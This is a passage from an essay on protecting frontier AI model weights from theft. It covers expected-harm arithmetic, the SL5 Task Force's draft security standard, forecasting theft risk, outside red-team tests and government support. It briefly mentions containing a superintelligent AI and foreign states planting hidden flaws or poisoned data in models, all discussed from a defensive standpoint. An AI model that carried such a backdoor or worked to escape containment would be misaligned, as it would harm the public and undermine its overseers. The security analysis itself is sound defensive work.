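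But the fatalist is wrong to conclude that preparation makes protection pointless. If protection cost 10 units, it would be worth buying with or without preparation, unless preparation cut the harm from a theft to about 33 units. A company could equally use its strong defences as an excuse not to prepare, since preparation avoids 32 units of harm without better protection and only 20 with it.

How much preparation helps depends on the model. Repairing software in advance prevents much of the harm a thief could do with a model that is mainly good at hacking. It does little against a rival state that wants the model for its own AI research. If preparation cut the harm only from 100 to 95, protection would still avoid 28.5 units, nearly as much as with no preparation.

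The example also leaves out timing. Repairs reduce the harm only if somebody finishes them before the theft. Suppose that three in four thefts happen before the repairs are finished without better protection, but only half do with it. The average harm from a theft is then 90 units for a company that only prepares and 80 for one that also improves protection, so their expected harms are 0.8 × 90 = 72 and 0.5 × 80 = 40 units. Protection now avoids 32 units of expected harm for a company that prepares, slightly more than for one that doesn't, because it allows more time to finish the repairs.

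In the 2025 talk, Thiergart reasoned similarly about the harder problem of containing a superintelligent AI. Thiergart thought that no system could contain one indefinitely, but that strong containment would allow more time to find a better solution.

Engineers can also expect some of their defences to fail and design the others accordingly. In the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, the physical cap on outgoing data is meant to keep the weights in even if the other measures fail. This fits the "assume breach" maxim of computer security. The standard also calls for AI chips that keep the model secret from the computer they are plugged into, in case an attacker controls that computer.

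### Forecasts and budgets

A forecaster who expects theft should estimate its probability at two or more levels of security effort. Aschenbrenner reports such a forecast from an unnamed security expert, who thought China could probably still steal an AGI's weights even after an all-out private effort, if this were its top priority. The expert thought getting the chance below 10% would more or less take a government project. The estimate is from 2024 and includes no figure for the private effort, but it is much more informative than "China will probably steal it" because the expert identified something that would help.

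A developer could be more exact by estimating the chance of theft under different plans. To use invented figures, it might put the chance over two years at 85% on its current plans, 65% if it delayed its next model by three months, and 30% with a sealed data centre partly funded by the government. With such estimates, a board could see how much each option would reduce the risk, and staff would have the reason for effort that the psychologists recommend.

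The main objection is that such figures are guesses, and only one can be tested, because the company can follow only one plan. Someone who wants a bigger budget can also choose a number that makes the higher effort look more effective. The company can partly address these problems by asking the same forecasters about things it will soon know, such as whether hired hackers will reach the weights in a one-month exercise. Forecasters who do badly on those questions deserve less trust on the others.

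The people who forecast theft should not set the security budget alone. A head of research who dislikes interruptions has a motive to call defence hopeless, and a head of security who wants a larger team has a motive to exaggerate what it could achieve. A board can hear both and pay for a trial when they disagree. A trial would also help a company whose managers don't know that effort works because they have never tried.

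Dividing the decision slows it down, and directors who know little about espionage may just defer to whoever sounds most expert. They may also miss the same risks the company does. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden flaw in a model for use in a war. The flaw doesn't hurt the company's profits in peacetime, so someone who looks only at the accounts has no reason to pay to prevent it.

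Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) go further in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, arguing that Washington must treat the security of frontier developers as "a national security responsibility, not a private business decision". Officials would then make the decision, and their job includes considering the harm a theft would do to people outside the company. But officials could also become fatalistic and conclude that spies always get in.

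### Keeping SL5 within reach

Most developers don't need SL5 today, and working under it would slow them down. A sensible compromise is to do the slow work on buildings and chips now and decide later whether to adopt SL5.

A company might, for instance, pay $1 billion now for the slow work. There is a 30% chance that by 2028 it has a model that a state will make a top priority. In that case SL5 would avoid $10 billion of expected harm and cost another $4 billion to run. Preparing now and deciding later is worth 0.3 × ($10 billion − $4 billion) − $1 billion = $0.8 billion. Running SL5 whether or not the model turns out to need it would lose an expected $2 billion, because the company would usually be paying for protection it didn't need. A company that waited until 2028 to start would save the first billion but have no SL5 when it mattered. (These figures are invented too.)

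The SL5 Task Force, which Thiergart helps to lead, has worked on this option since March 2025. It had about 40 members in May 2025, and by March 2026 its technical side alone had 100, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data centre operators. Its listed contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer. Contributors don't necessarily endorse everything in the draft standard, but they would have had little reason to help if they thought defence against states was hopeless.

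The standard shows why the work takes so long. All equipment with access to the protected network must be in specially built rooms without windows or wireless devices. Each room must have double doors that stop one person from following another in, and two vetted people must always be present. The machines that hold the weights can run only approved, signed programs. The chips are a harder problem because, according to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the computer's main processor to keep their memory private, and chip makers don't promise protection against someone who attacks the hardware itself. So developers have to ask for better features while the makers are still designing the chips, years before delivery.

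Some of the software work can wait, because AI will probably make it cheaper, but AI can't do much to speed up concrete work or the building of a chip factory. Aschenbrenner adds that a government will eventually insist on strong security anyway, and that researchers will lose much more time if their company has to introduce it all at once.

However, the option to switch on SL5 doesn't protect the weights until the change is complete. The draft standard's goal is for developers to be able to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives three to six months, and the institute's profile, *Lisa Thiergart*, gives one to three. If the chance of theft were 10% a month during the change, a company would have a 47% chance of losing the weights in six months, 27% in three months and 10% in one. A developer that needs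 six months must therefore decide at least six months before it has the model it wants to protect.

A company may also never decide to move to SL5. It could keep putting off the move into its secure buildings because it is inconvenient, and point to the half-finished buildings whenever anyone asked about spies. To guard against this, it could announce in advance which model abilities would make it move to SL5, and let an outsider judge when a model has them.

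The Task Force's main published result so far is the draft standard, which covers only the slow parts and leaves some large questions open. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without the government's help, or whether anyone can reliably detect data that an attacker has prepared to corrupt a model. They also aren't sure that even several layers of encryption could protect a long-distance connection between sites from a state. If it couldn't, developers would have to move large amounts of data between sites on encrypted disks.

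The next results should be more practical. The SL5 Task Force is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. The group wants people to test the components on site and measure how much researchers' productivity changes when their network has no outside connection. That measurement could be especially useful because Karnofsky's pessimism and Brundage's optimism both depend on how much time researchers would lose, and neither of them can cite a published figure.

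The schedule is tight. MATS's page describes the technology as necessary within one to two years, and the Institute for Security and Technology expects that, on the default path, AI will probably be able to automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5. That forecast is pessimistic, but it covers only the default path, which the Task Force exists to change.

### Goals within reach

A company that can't reach SL5 soon still needs a goal it can achieve. One option is Brundage's aim of protecting only the weights of the most important models. He would count it a success if no weights could leave a data centre without several people's approval, and if the company could choose more security or more convenience for each model. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes starting with the models that companies use internally. These are a good first choice because they suit tight limits on outgoing data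 and may be the most valuable to steal.

Aschenbrenner's interim goal is for security to stay ahead of what spies are currently willing to do. He argued in 2024 that China had not yet understood how much advanced AI would matter and was not yet trying its hardest to steal it, so American companies could begin by defending against ordinary economic espionage and strengthen their defences as the spying intensified. This approach makes it easier to start, but a company may not notice when the spies start trying harder. The more openly developers say that their models can speed up AI research, the less they can count on a rival state's lack of interest.

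He also points to trading firms, whose employees could give away a firm's whole advantage in an hour's conversation but mostly don't. This shows that private companies can keep secrets that would fit in somebody's head. It is weaker evidence that they can keep secrets from states, which can offer or threaten things that a competing trader can't.

Ordinary theft is common enough to justify the modest first goal of preventing it. Thiergart mentioned an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design. A company that stops one dishonest employee from taking files has achieved something, even if it never manages to stop a spy service.

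Managers may choose the easiest interim goals and then stop. Some steps, such as sealing half of a data centre, also achieve little on their own. The best interim goals are both useful in themselves and necessary for the next stage. Cutting the number of people who can access the weights meets both conditions, since it immediately reduces the risk from criminals and leaves fewer people to vet for SL5.

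### Tests by outsiders

Testing is the most direct way to find out whether extra effort helps. *AI Security Priorities* draws on interviews with more than 20 leaders from industry, government and other organisations, who were asked to rank possible projects. Writing specifications for top-level red-teaming, in which friendly hackers imitate a real attacker, came second for cost-effectiveness. Ways to audit AI companies came seventh for importance.

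Three of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells this kind of testing, and two of them own shares in it. They disclosed this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check whether the method or the recommendations favoured Irregular. The ranking could still reflect whom the authors chose to interview. But the case for testing doesn't depend on the ranking, because a company that never tests its defences can keep mistaken beliefs about them.

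A test is most useful when the testers are nearly as good as the real attacker. Suppose a board thinks its defences are equally likely to be strong or weak. Expert testers would get through weak defences 80% of the time and strong ones 20% of the time. If they fail, the board should raise its estimate that the defences are strong from 50% to 80%. Ordinary consultants cost less, but might get through weak defences only 30% of the time and strong ones 10%. If they fail, the board should raise its estimate only to 56%, but if they succeed, it should lower it to 25%. Cheap tests are therefore better at exposing weak defences than at confirming strong ones.

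The government test attacks Nevo proposes would include spying methods that commercial firms can't copy. The testers would sometimes start with an employee's login to see how much damage a dishonest insider could do. The developer would have to fix critical problems quickly. But such tests show outsiders the company's weaknesses in detail, and a spy among the testers could pass that information on.

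Auditors also need to agree on what to check. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the American think tank FAI, says existing standards work well for the data centres they were written for but have gaps for AI. For example, they don't define model weights as critical data, and they include no points for inspecting traffic that passes directly between AI chips. Developers have to either treat their buildings like ordinary data centres or invent their own rules. An auditor who approves a company under an ordinary standard may have checked very little of what protects the weights.

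### What to ask governments for

*AI Security Priorities* ranked a national strategy of deterrence as the most important project. The strategy would aim to make states less willing to steal or sabotage AI systems, and no company can carry it out alone. In the example with 100 units of harm, a threat of retaliation that deterred a quarter of the thieves would cut the chance of theft from 0.8 to 0.6 without any change in the company's own defences. But a government has to know who stole the weights before it can retaliate, and a theft may stay hidden for years.

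Companies also need government help with vetting staff. Thiergart considers American security clearances too slow for the AI industry, and thinks that dividing up information as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce productivity too much. Nevo suggests new screening methods and, if necessary, exceptions to employment law, which have a precedent in the nuclear industry. Developers should make these requests specific, since a general appeal for government help is easy to make and to ignore.

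Governments can reward good security as well as require it. Thiergart proposes cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations for companies that reach a certain security level. This could appeal to developers that mainly worry about security slowing them down, because they would regain some of the lost time when they built their next data centre.

A developer could easily use its need for help as another excuse to wait. The American government's security record is mixed, as the OPM breach showed, and it may take years to agree on a programme. Nearly everything a company can do in the meantime, such as reducing access or commissioning tests, would still be useful if the help arrived.

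Nevo's proposed pilot sites would be particularly useful to a company that had run out of time to secure a model itself. The government would build them mainly to test equipment and train staff, but in an emergency they could also house a model that proved, after training, more dangerous than anyone had expected. Moving the model there would protect its weights only if nobody had already stolen them and the company deleted its less secure copies.
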